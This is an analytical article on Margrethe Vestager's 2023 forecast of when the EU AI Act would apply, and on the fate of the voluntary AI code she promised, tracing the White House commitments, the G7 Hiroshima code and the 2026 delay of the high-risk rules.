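# Margrethe Vestager's 2023 forecast of when the EU AI Act would apply, and the voluntary code meant to fill the gap

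## What did Vestager predict and propose in May 2023?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence. It was still a draft on 31 May 2023, when Margrethe Vestager, an Executive Vice-President of the European Commission (the EU's executive, which proposes its laws), spoke in Luleå, in northern Sweden. She forecast when the law would start to apply and set out a plan for the time until then.

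Before the day's meeting, Vestager told reporters that the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years "in the best of cases", a wait she called "way too late" (Blenkinsop, *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*, Reuters). At the press conference afterwards, she promised to "advance a draft" of a code of conduct for AI "within the next weeks". Companies could then adopt the code voluntarily (Blenkinsop, 2023, *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks*, a later Reuters report).

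Vestager, a Danish politician, ran the Commission's digital and competition policy. She was in Luleå for the fourth ministerial meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for coordinating trade and technology policy. The two sides had set it up on 15 June 2021, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology council* (2023). The TTC could not make law.

The Commission had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers sit, then had to agree on it. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Parliament was due to vote on its own position in mid-June 2023, and the three institutions would then settle a common text in negotiations called trilogues. The vote and the first trilogue both took place on 14 June, two weeks after Luleå, according to the chronology in the Council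 of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, had meanwhile exposed a gap in the draft. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mostly by what people use them for, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. A chatbot that can write an essay, a contract or a piece of code has no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly. The Council's position included a new title for AI systems that can serve many purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. But it left the duties to implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission would write later. Those provisions had not changed since a compromise text of late September 2022, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position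 on the AI Act*, so they predated ChatGPT.

### The forecast

The press reported three versions of Vestager's forecast within six days. The Reuters wording of 31 May is the most precise. On 1 June, Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023) quoted her as saying that the law would have no impact for "give or take two or three years, in the best possible case". By 5 June she had named a year, telling journalists in Brussels that the Act would "only have legislative effects in 2026" (Newman, 2023, *EU, US push for 'global AI code of conduct' by year-end*).

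These forecasts are more consistent than they seem. Two and a half to three years from 31 May 2023 runs from the end of November 2025 to the end of May 2026, which mostly matches the forecast of 2026. "Two or three years" would begin in mid-2025 if counted from the meeting, but Science|Business placed that quotation straight after Vestager's hope for a deal by the end of 2023. If she was counting from the deal, the range is the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

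The phrase "in the best of cases" makes Vestager's figure an earliest date, not a central estimate. She gave no most likely date and no worst case. Read literally, her forecast would be wrong only if the Act began to apply before late November 2025, which makes it harder to prove wrong than it sounds, and also less informative.

AP reported that the rules "won't take effect for up to three years", which treats the longest wait in Vestager's best case as an upper limit. AFP's *EU, US prepare common code of conduct on artificial intelligence* (2023) kept the forecast as a minimum, reporting that the rules would not enter into force before 2025, but it introduced a different legal term, entry into force.

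EU law distinguishes "entry into force" from "application". A regulation enters into force when it becomes part of the legal order, which for the AI Act was the twentieth day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal. A rule applies from the day people must obey it. The finished Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but generally applies from 2 August 2026, with some parts applying earlier and some later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The phrase in the Reuters report, "take effect", could mean either. Vestager almost certainly meant application, because a deal at the end of 2023 would have brought entry into force within months, well before 2026.

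Vestager did not explain in these remarks how she reached her forecast, but the timeline is easy to reconstruct. The first step was a political deal, which she hoped for by the end of 2023. Parliament and the Council would then have to adopt the text formally and the EU would have to publish it, which takes some months. A transition period would follow, with its length set in the law itself.

That length was in dispute. Article 85 of the Commission's proposal put it at 24 months after entry into force. On 3 May 2022 the French government, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise text that raised it to 36. Its reasons, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), were that member states needed longer to prepare for enforcement and companies needed longer to adapt, given how heavily the Act would weigh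 on them. It also cited the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Council seems to have kept the 36 months in the position that it adopted that December. (In the French text the general date was not the only one: member states would have had 12 months to set up the Act's governance bodies.)

With a deal on the last day of 2023, the dates come out like this:

| Time for formal adoption and publication | 24-month transition | 36-month transition |
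|---|---|---|
| Almost none | End of December 2025 (2 years 7 months after Luleå) | End of December 2026 (3 years 7 months) |
| Five months | End of May 2026 (3 years) | End of May 2027 (4 years) |

The 24-month column matches Vestager's range almost exactly, and the 36-month column lies wholly outside it. Her best case therefore seems to have required the negotiators to finish by the end of the year, the formalities to take no more than about five months, and the final text to adopt the Commission's shorter transition rather than the Council's longer one. None of this was certain in May 2023. As late as 24 November, after four trilogues, the Council of the EU still listed "entry into force" among the political issues for the negotiators to resolve.

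### The voluntary code

Vestager's timetable for the code also shifted, and more quickly. Before the meeting she spoke of discussions "in the coming weeks, a few months", with industry taking part. After it she promised a draft "within the next weeks" and hoped for a final proposal "very, very soon". On 5 June, Newman reported that the outer limit was "at the latest by the end of this year". That deadline came from the G7, a group of large advanced economies. Its leaders had just launched the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to set common rules for AI, at their May summit in Japan. Vestager said it would be even better to finish sooner.

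Vestager promised only a draft "within weeks", which on any ordinary reading means June or July 2023. The end of the year was the deadline for a finished code that countries and companies could join. Agence Europe's *EU and United States seek to reassure on state of relations* quoted her describing the same sequence of a draft, then a final proposal "for industry to commit to voluntarily". The final proposal would still need signatures. AFP blurred the difference between the draft and the finished code when it reported that the EU and US "would soon release a voluntary code of conduct". Nothing in Vestager's reported remarks of 5 June withdrew the earlier promise of a quick draft.

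On 31 May, the code existed only as a two-page briefing note. Mark Scott, a Politico journalist who spoke to Vestager in Luleå, told Hendrix (2023), in *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, that the Commission had written the note by itself and Vestager had handed it to Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, over lunch. Scott said that officials had added the code to the agenda at the last minute and discussed the note on the meeting's last day. Each side had since picked officials to work out what the code would contain. They aimed to present a transatlantic text at a G7 meeting in the autumn.

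Few details of the code's content came out. Blenkinsop reported that Vestager, in a tweet after the press conference, mentioned watermarking (marking AI-generated material so that people or software can recognise it) and external audits as possible elements. Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) described the goal as non-binding international standards on risk audits, transparency and other matters for companies that develop AI. Vestager insisted that the parties had to agree on specifics, not just general statements, but Scott thought it would be hard to get Brussels and Washington to agree on anything "beyond platitudes".

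Audits also posed a practical difficulty, which came up at a panel in Luleå where Vestager presented the code to companies and civil society groups. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the panel that progress in AI was fast and poorly measured, according to Ford (2023), in *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report*. He wanted the EU and US to start by funding the development of standards and evaluations, and eventually to adopt a common set. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that audits had to be rigorous and free of industry capture. If Amodei was right, a code could call for external audits within weeks, but auditors would have had few agreed methods to use.

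Vestager wanted many countries beyond the TTC's two members to join the code. At the press conference she said she hoped to work "with our friends in Canada, in the UK, in Japan, in India", according to AFP, and at the panel she named India and Indonesia. Science|Business reported that the G7 countries and invited partners such as India and Indonesia together had about a third of the world's population. The G7 was the obvious forum for this, and Raimondo told the panel that the TTC's work would ultimately become part of the G7's. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for industry, was preparing another voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, under which companies would follow the Act's provisions early.

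Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, made the main American argument for the code. He said there is "almost always a gap" between when a new technology starts to affect people and when governments work out how to legislate or regulate, and that voluntary codes open to all like-minded countries could fill it. NY1's *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that he also spoke of "the fierce urgency of now", especially for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Vestager similarly argued that democracies had to deliver both by legislating and by "bridging the now and the legislative impact".

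The argument has merit, but it covered two different situations. The EU had a bill well under way and a rough date for it. The United States had neither, and Scott expected no American legislation on AI before 2024. The code was therefore a stopgap in Europe but might be the only set of rules Americans had for a long time. Vestager also told journalists on 5 June that the talks on the code would inform the negotiations on the AI Act, in which she was going to take part.

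None of this made it into the text the two sides agreed. The *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), which the Office of the US Trade Representative published that day, does not mention a code of conduct for AI. The only code in it is the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which covers online platforms. On AI, the two sides reported that they had launched three expert groups, which were working on terminology, on standards and tools for risk management, and on monitoring risks. The groups had already produced a list of 65 key terms and a survey of which AI standards each side was helping to write. The two sides also decided to add "special emphasis on generative AI" to their existing joint roadmap on trustworthy AI, and noted that this would complement the G7's Hiroshima process.

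The omission was most likely a matter of timing. A 24-page draft of the statement was circulating before the ministers met, according to Inquirer's *EU, US to weigh China, AI, trade strains at high-level Sweden talks*, while the Commission's note only came up on the final day. Blinken and Raimondo spoke warmly of the code in Luleå, but the United States made no written commitment to it. Scott said it was still unclear whether the Commerce Department, and perhaps the White House's National Security Council, would agree to the Commission's text.

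## When did the AI Act take effect, and was the forecast right?

Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, 38 months after Vestager forecast a wait of 30 to 36 months. But its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The forecast therefore looks too pessimistic for the prohibitions and far too optimistic for the high-risk rules.

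### From the deal to publication

Vestager had set out the steps behind her forecast in an interview published on 29 May 2023, two days before the Luleå meeting. She hoped for a first trilogue before the summer and a result by the end of the year. The law would then take "at least one, if not two years, to come into force", Matos Neves reported in *EU Commission expects first bloc-wide AI law to be adopted this year* (2023).

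The first trilogue took place before the summer, as Vestager had hoped, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. That was three weeks ahead of her deadline. She had been predicting a deal within the year since at least 30 April, when she spoke to reporters in Japan, according to Reuters' *EU tech tsar Vestager sees political agreement on AI law this year* (2023).

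The transition period was also close to what her best case required. In June 2023 the Commission's 24 months already looked more likely to be adopted than the Council's 36, according to *The final sprint for the EU's AI Act* by Abbady, a technology lawyer in The Hague. Abbady concluded that the Act might apply from the first half of 2026, which is close to Vestager's own range. The legislators chose 24 months as the general rule, with some shorter and longer exceptions. In the original text, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, prohibitions applied after six months. Duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots, applied after twelve. High-risk AI in regulated products got the Council's 36 months.

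The delay came during formal approval and publication. Member states' ambassadors approved the final text on 2 February 2024, and the full Parliament approved it on 13 March. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) then listed a legal and linguistic check for April, publication for May and the first prohibitions for December. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May. In its press release that day, the Council of the EU (2024) expected publication "in the coming days". The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act Legislation Adopted by the European Council* gave June 2026 as the date of full application. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, more than seven weeks after the Council's vote, and it entered into force on 1 August.

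Those weeks explain most, but not all, of the two months by which general application missed Vestager's range. With a 24-month transition, the Act could have applied by 31 May 2026 only if the EU had published it by about 10 May 2024, and the Council had not yet voted by then. If the EU had published the Act within days of the vote, general application would have fallen in mid-June 2026, still a couple of weeks late. The Act took nearly eight months to go from political deal to entry into force, and Vestager's range allowed for less than six.

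### What began when

The dates below come from the Act's Article 113, as amended in 2026.

| Date | What began, or will begin | Months since 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | 14 |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions | 20 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 26 |
| 2 August 2026 | General application and the start of enforcement | 38 |
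| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added in 2026 | 42 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III | 54 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I | 62 |

Eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. They include bans on social scoring, on scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

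Six months later, providers of general-purpose models had to start documenting their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers that broke these rules, because legislators had delayed Article 101, which gives it that power (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising the Act, could enforce the duties only from 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

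In August 2026, chatbot providers also had to start telling users that they were dealing with a machine, and labels became compulsory for deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI. EUbusiness says enforcement of the original prohibitions began the same day, 18 months after they became binding. The newest prohibitions, which applied from 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

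The remaining rules are for high-risk AI. Annex III covers uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Some high-risk systems will still be exempt after August 2028. A system that is already on the market when its rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit has been lawfully sold by then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Postponing the rules therefore gave companies more time both to prepare and to market systems that may never have to comply in their current form.

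### Why the high-risk rules slipped

Under the Act as first published, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12.

The main official reason was a shortage of technical standards. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management and accuracy, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn these into specifications that engineers can work to. Companies do not have to use the standards, but if they do, the authorities presume that their systems meet the legal requirements those standards cover (a "presumption of conformity").

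In May 2023, the same month as Vestager's forecast, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. That would have given companies at least 15 months to use them before the rules applied. The bodies missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after the original date for Annex III. The rest were still in development at that point, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated.

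Pressure for a delay was building well before the second deadline passed. Poland raised the idea of a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The signatories, who included Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral AI, also wanted enforcement to wait until practical standards and guidance existed.

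The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters. He said the Commission was legally bound to uphold the deadlines. The Commission cannot suspend an EU law by announcement, but it can propose to amend one, and another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for a package of digital simplification measures due later that year.

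That package arrived on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after the refusal. According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission presented it as a response to EU leaders' October 2024 call for action on two reports about Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The delay was therefore part of a wider push for competitiveness and was also meant to fix the timetable.

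The Commission at first proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply once it confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available, with a delay of up to 16 months, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). This would have tied the delay to its cause but left companies unsure when the law would bind them. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates, and for Annex III they chose the full 16 months.

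They had little time to agree. If the amendment was not law by 2 August 2026, the Annex III rules would apply on that day as originally written, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* pointed out. Talks stalled in the spring even though both sides already backed the new dates, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. (Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which conflicts with the Official Journal.)

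The final act is dated 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. EU acts usually enter into force twenty days after publication. That would have been 13 August, too late to prevent the old date from taking effect, so the legislators had shortened the wait to three days.

### Was the delay justified?

The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain why an EU law was adopted. Standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. In their view, keeping the August 2026 date would have added costs for companies that outweighed the benefit of keeping it. Parliament's stated aim was to prevent legal uncertainty, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). A company that designed its own way of complying in 2026 might have had to redo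 the work once the standards came out, and in some countries it might have had no regulator to ask.

This is a decent argument, but a rule can apply without standards. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 without a single harmonised standard, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It pointed providers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead. Providers of high-risk systems, however, had no comparable substitute ready, and the legislators listed the lack of "alternative guidance" among their reasons.

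Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in 2025 that a delay would serve companies that wanted less regulation altogether and harm fundamental rights. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, thought some delay acceptable but worried that the law would lose the momentum it needed to work if the delay was long.

By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus did not fix this. She calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that they mainly gave the EU more time.

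That is too harsh as a description of the whole Omnibus. The legislators moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. They also added new prohibitions and narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Raposo has a point about Annex III, though. Parliament said that the Act's main provisions stay in place, so companies face much the same duties, starting 16 months later than originally planned.

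How useful that time is depends mostly on the standards bodies, which had published one standard by October 2026, with 14 months to go. The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or amend the Act a second time. The legislators evidently saw this risk, since they called on the Commission in the recitals to have supporting measures ready "in due time".

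### Scoring the forecast

No stage of the Act began between 30 November 2025 and 31 May 2026, the range Vestager forecast. The table compares that range, and the looser forecast she made on 5 June 2023, with the actual dates and those now scheduled.

| What counts as taking effect | Date | Against the 31 May range | Against "in 2026" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any binding rule | 2 February 2025 | 10 months before it | 11 months before it |
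| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 months before it | 5 months before it |
| General application | 2 August 2026 | 2 months after it | Correct |
| High-risk rules, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 18 months after it | 11 months after it |
| High-risk rules, Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 26 months after it | 19 months after it |

The date of general application is the fairest test of Vestager's forecast. Lawyers were estimating that date at the time, and the Council meant the same date when it announced the December 2023 deal and said the Act should apply from 2026. Vestager's range ended about two months too early, a small error for a law that Parliament had not yet voted on. She was also describing the best case, so a somewhat later date does not contradict her.

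If any binding rule counts, Vestager's forecast was wrong, because the first rules applied sooner than her best case allowed. The legislators gave the prohibitions a much shorter transition than the rest of the Act. She could hardly have expected this in May 2023, when the proposals that Abbady described all gave the substantive rules at least 24 months.

For the high-risk rules, the forecast was right only as a minimum. None of them applied before November 2025, so "in the best of cases" holds, but someone who planned around three years would be a year and a half too early for Annex III and more than two years too early for Annex I. Most of this error dates from 2026. Until the Omnibus became law, the Annex III rules were due on 2 August 2026, and the forecast would have been two months out for them as well. Vestager's steps covered making the law but not preparing the standards, which the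 Commission had only just requested.

Vestager's forecast could also be judged by the rules on general-purpose models, because she was worried about these models. Blenkinsop reported that she called generative AI "a complete game-changer" at the Luleå press conference. By this test the result is mixed, since the duties took effect four months before her range began and the power to enforce them followed two months after it ended.

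Vestager's looser forecast of 5 June was more accurate on general application and enforcement, which both began in 2026. But Newman reported her as saying that the Act would "only" have effects then, and the prohibitions had already applied to companies for almost a year when 2026 began.

Vestager's forecast in the 29 May interview best fits the first binding rules. One to two years after a deal at the end of 2023 means the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, and both the first prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models took effect in that period. General application came about seven months after that period, which fits another estimate she gave within the same two days. She does not seem to have told reporters that the law might take effect in stages.

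## What became of the code promised within weeks?

The EU and the United States seem never to have published the joint draft that Vestager promised. The G7 did publish a code on 30 October 2023, 152 days after the Luleå meeting. Most of its headings match promises that the White House had obtained from American AI companies in July.

### The missing draft

In December 2023, The New York Times reported that there was still no shared code and that the United States had issued its own guidelines. According to the article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, Vestager had urged colleagues in Brussels after the talks in Luleå to spread her social media post about the code, which she described as a "huge step".

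The article also described a clash in Luleå that contrasted with the warm public remarks. One unnamed attendee, the only source for this account, said Blinken criticised Europe for pressing ahead with AI rules that could harm American companies, and Breton retorted that the United States could not dictate European policy. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that Blinken had emphasised the need for a "unified approach" to AI, which does not contradict the attendee's account.

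The two sides may also have disagreed about the code's content. The EU reportedly wanted it to follow the AI Act's requirements, and the US resisted, according to *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2023), an analysis by two lawyers at Arnold & Porter. The analysis doesn't name its source, but the report is plausible, because such a code would have asked American companies to follow much of the EU's law years before it applied and without any vote in Congress.

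None of this shows why the draft never came out. A more ordinary explanation is that both sides could do the work elsewhere. The Americans were already dealing directly with the companies, and the G7 had its own process.

### The White House goes first

The American effort probably began before Vestager handed over her two-page note. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told The New York Times that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were asked in May, after a White House meeting, to draw up rules for themselves. Microsoft sent in suggestions, and Raimondo returned them and told the company to add more. Table.Media's *International rules for AI* (2023) reported, citing information from Brussels, that by 12 July the White House had decided everything was going too slowly and was making its own push.

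On 21 July, 51 days after Luleå, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, which the White House published in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it). They also promised to develop watermarking or something similar, and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do.

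Smith called the method "brilliant" because officials asked companies what they could do and then pushed them to do more. The drawback is that the companies wrote the first draft of their own obligations. The New York Times noted that most of them were already doing third-party testing. Still, the White House got seven companies to agree to a text in the time Vestager had allowed for a draft.

The Commission had no visible part in this. The White House listed 20 governments it had consulted, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but no EU institution. The following week Blinken and Raimondo, the two American secretaries who had backed Vestager's code in Luleå, set out their plans in an op-ed, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They intended to take the American commitments to the G7, where the Commission had hoped to present a transatlantic code, and to "expand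 and internationalise" them through the Hiroshima process. They mentioned the TTC only as a place to align domestic approaches.

### How the work moved to the G7

In May, G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year, according to Table.Media's *G7 agrees on Code of Conduct for AI* (2023). The G7 did not plan to write a code at that stage. Japan, which held the presidency, then asked members for their views on a common framework by 12 July.

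At an online meeting on 7 September, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) made a firm commitment to develop a code for organisations that build advanced AI. They called this "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and listed ten principles that could underpin the code.

By October the list had grown to eleven. Věra Jourová, by then the Commission's digital chief, launched a consultation with a Japanese minister while in Kyoto for a forum on internet governance, EU Reporter (2023) reported. She said the code for companies still needed work, according to South China Morning Post's *EU and Japan see converging thinking*. Foo (2023) reported for Reuters that she also described the code as a bridge until regulation was in place. Vestager had given it the same purpose in May.

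The Commission ran its survey on the eleven draft principles from 13 to 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*. G7 members planned to compile the code only after the survey (Covington, 2023). So the public had a week to comment on the principles and apparently no chance to comment on the code, which the G7 published ten days after the survey closed.

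The table shows where each of the code's eleven actions first appeared among these texts. The descriptions are shortened.

| Action in the Hiroshima code | First appeared in |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify and reduce risks throughout development, including by testing | White House commitments, July |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | White House commitments, July (vulnerabilities only) |
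| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | White House commitments, July |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | White House commitments, July (information sharing only) |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | G7 ministers' list, September |
| 6. Invest in security | White House commitments, July |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | White House commitments, July |
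| 8. Prioritise research on risks | White House commitments, July |
| 9. Build AI for the world's greatest challenges | White House commitments, July |
| 10. Advance international technical standards | G7 ministers' list, September |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Draft principles, October |

All eight American commitments have a counterpart in the code, and some of the wording barely changed. In July the companies agreed to report their systems' "areas of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the G7 changed "areas" to "domains". On the day the code was released, Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, welcomed it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, partly because it built on the July commitments.

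The Commission told a different story. In its press release of 30 October, the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), it traced the code to its own announcement in Luleå and said it had worked with G7 partners on the text ever since. There is probably something to both accounts. The May mandate, as Table.Media described it, did not include a code, and Vestager was calling for one within days, so the Commission can fairly claim to have pushed for the format early. But the headings look largely American. (The Commission's note might have contained similar ones. It does not seem to be public, so nobody outside can check.)

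### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages of voluntary guidance for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it. The G7 did not define "most advanced", so developers largely decide for themselves whether they are covered. Schildkraut and Millar read the code as excluding businesses that only use someone else's model.

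The most detailed part is about testing. Developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release, using their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The G7 listed dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical systems and critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should document the tests and keep records of their datasets and design decisions so that others can trace what went wrong.

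Under the G7 code, developers should watch for incidents and misuse after release. The G7 encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to pay outsiders who find flaws, for example through bounties. Developers should also share information with each other, public authorities and, where relevant, the public about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The G7 set no deadline for reporting an incident and named no authority to receive the reports.

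Under the code, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering their safety evaluations, the system's important limitations, its risks to society and the results of red-teaming. This is one of the easier duties for outsiders to check because they can see whether a company has published a report, but the G7 did not specify how much detail is enough.

Developers should keep model weights in a protected environment with limited access and run a programme to detect insider threats. To help people recognise AI-generated content, they should, "where technically feasible", attach data that identifies the service or model behind it and try to build tools that let users check whether an item came from their system.

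The remaining actions are mostly statements of priority. Developers should fund safety research, work on problems such as climate change and global health, contribute to technical standards, and take care over training data. The G7 only encourages "appropriate safeguards" for copyright.

The G7 also let each jurisdiction take its "own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. In September, the ministers had said more explicitly that approaches to the principles could range from legal frameworks to voluntary commitments. This flexibility made agreement possible between the EU, which was about to pass a binding law, and the United States, which was not. Schildkraut and Millar take it as proof that no consensus existed beneath the high-level principles. They are right about regulation, and right that companies would still have to meet different rules in different places. But they also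 describe the code as high-level principles rather than concrete requirements, which understates how specific its sections on testing and security are. Those sections are more specific than the "platitudes" that Mark Scott had feared in June.

### Watermarking and audits

Watermarking, one of the two elements Vestager suggested after Luleå, appears by name in the code among several techniques for identifying AI-generated content.

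The code does not include external audits. The closest equivalent is the "independent external testing" in its first action. Testers try out a system and report what it does, while auditors check a company or system against agreed criteria and give a verdict on whether it meets them. Under the code, a developer can hire outside testers, choose what they look at and summarise the results itself. The G7 suggests that developers assess for themselves whether they follow the code as a whole.

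The final principle of the October draft covered "data input controls and audits", according to the law firm Wiggin. In the published code this became "data input measures", along with protections for personal data and intellectual property. The audits in the draft seem to have been of data rather than whole AI systems, so they were probably not the ones Vestager had in mind. Those had most likely been removed earlier, if they were ever in a G7 text at all.

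### What was missing on 30 October

The code had no signatories when it came out. G7 leaders (2023) called on developers to commit to it, and the Commission said it would announce the first signatories "in the near future". Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) noted the same day that no list of signatories was available. Inflection said that it and "a group of leading AI companies" supported the code, but a statement of support is weaker than a signature.

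The code had no monitoring either. The G7 promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that also does research for the G7) and others. Reporting under the code came later.

The code also contained no penalties. That is normal for a voluntary text, but the White House commitments had a possible means of enforcement that the code lacked at release. Schildkraut and Millar point out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can punish deceptive business practices. It had already sanctioned companies for breaking privacy policies they had adopted voluntarily, and it might be able to treat a broken public commitment on AI the same way. The argument might also apply to the Hiroshima code, but only for companies that had publicly committed to it.

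### Was the promise kept?

The Commission told The New York Times that Europe and the United States had "worked together closely" on AI policy and that the G7 had unveiled a voluntary code in October. The State Department cited "ongoing, constructive conversations" that included the G7 accord. Neither identified a joint EU–US draft in the replies the newspaper reported.

The Commission can reasonably argue that the G7 code was the intended result, since Inside Privacy reported that the plan in Luleå was already to put a joint proposal before G7 leaders. But The New York Times is right that the transatlantic stage produced no public result. How far the promise was kept therefore depends on whether it meant the G7 code or a public result from the transatlantic stage.

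Vestager did not keep the promise of a draft "within the next weeks". No draft appeared in June or July. The ministers' ten principles came out after 14 weeks and the eleven draft principles after 19, and both were G7 texts. Officials may well have exchanged drafts in private, which could count as "advancing" a draft. But according to an AP report carried by Global News, she also said that officials would seek feedback from industry, which requires a text that industry can read. She already had the two-page note, so the promised draft must have meant something more.

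The final proposal that she promised "very, very soon" is harder to judge, because the phrase sets no deadline. Five months is quick for an agreement among seven countries and the EU, but slow for a text that was supposed to follow a draft due within weeks. AI companies also released new models in the meantime, so the proposal is best judged as late. Her forecast was closer on substance, since the G7 did produce a final text that industry could voluntarily commit to.

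Newman reported the third version of Vestager's promise, a code "at the latest by the end of this year". The code arrived two months before that deadline, but Vestager wanted one that companies had joined, and on 30 October none had formally done so.

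## Did voluntary commitments fill the gap before the law applied?

Voluntary commitments filled only a small part of the gap. Vestager argued that a code would protect people while the law was unfinished. By August 2026 there were three main schemes, and five of eight leading developers had joined at least two. But the Hiroshima code had no public reporting for its first 15 months, the AI Pact mostly asked companies to prepare for the law, and the EU published its Code of Practice only 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. The studies of these schemes do not show that they made any company safer.

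### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

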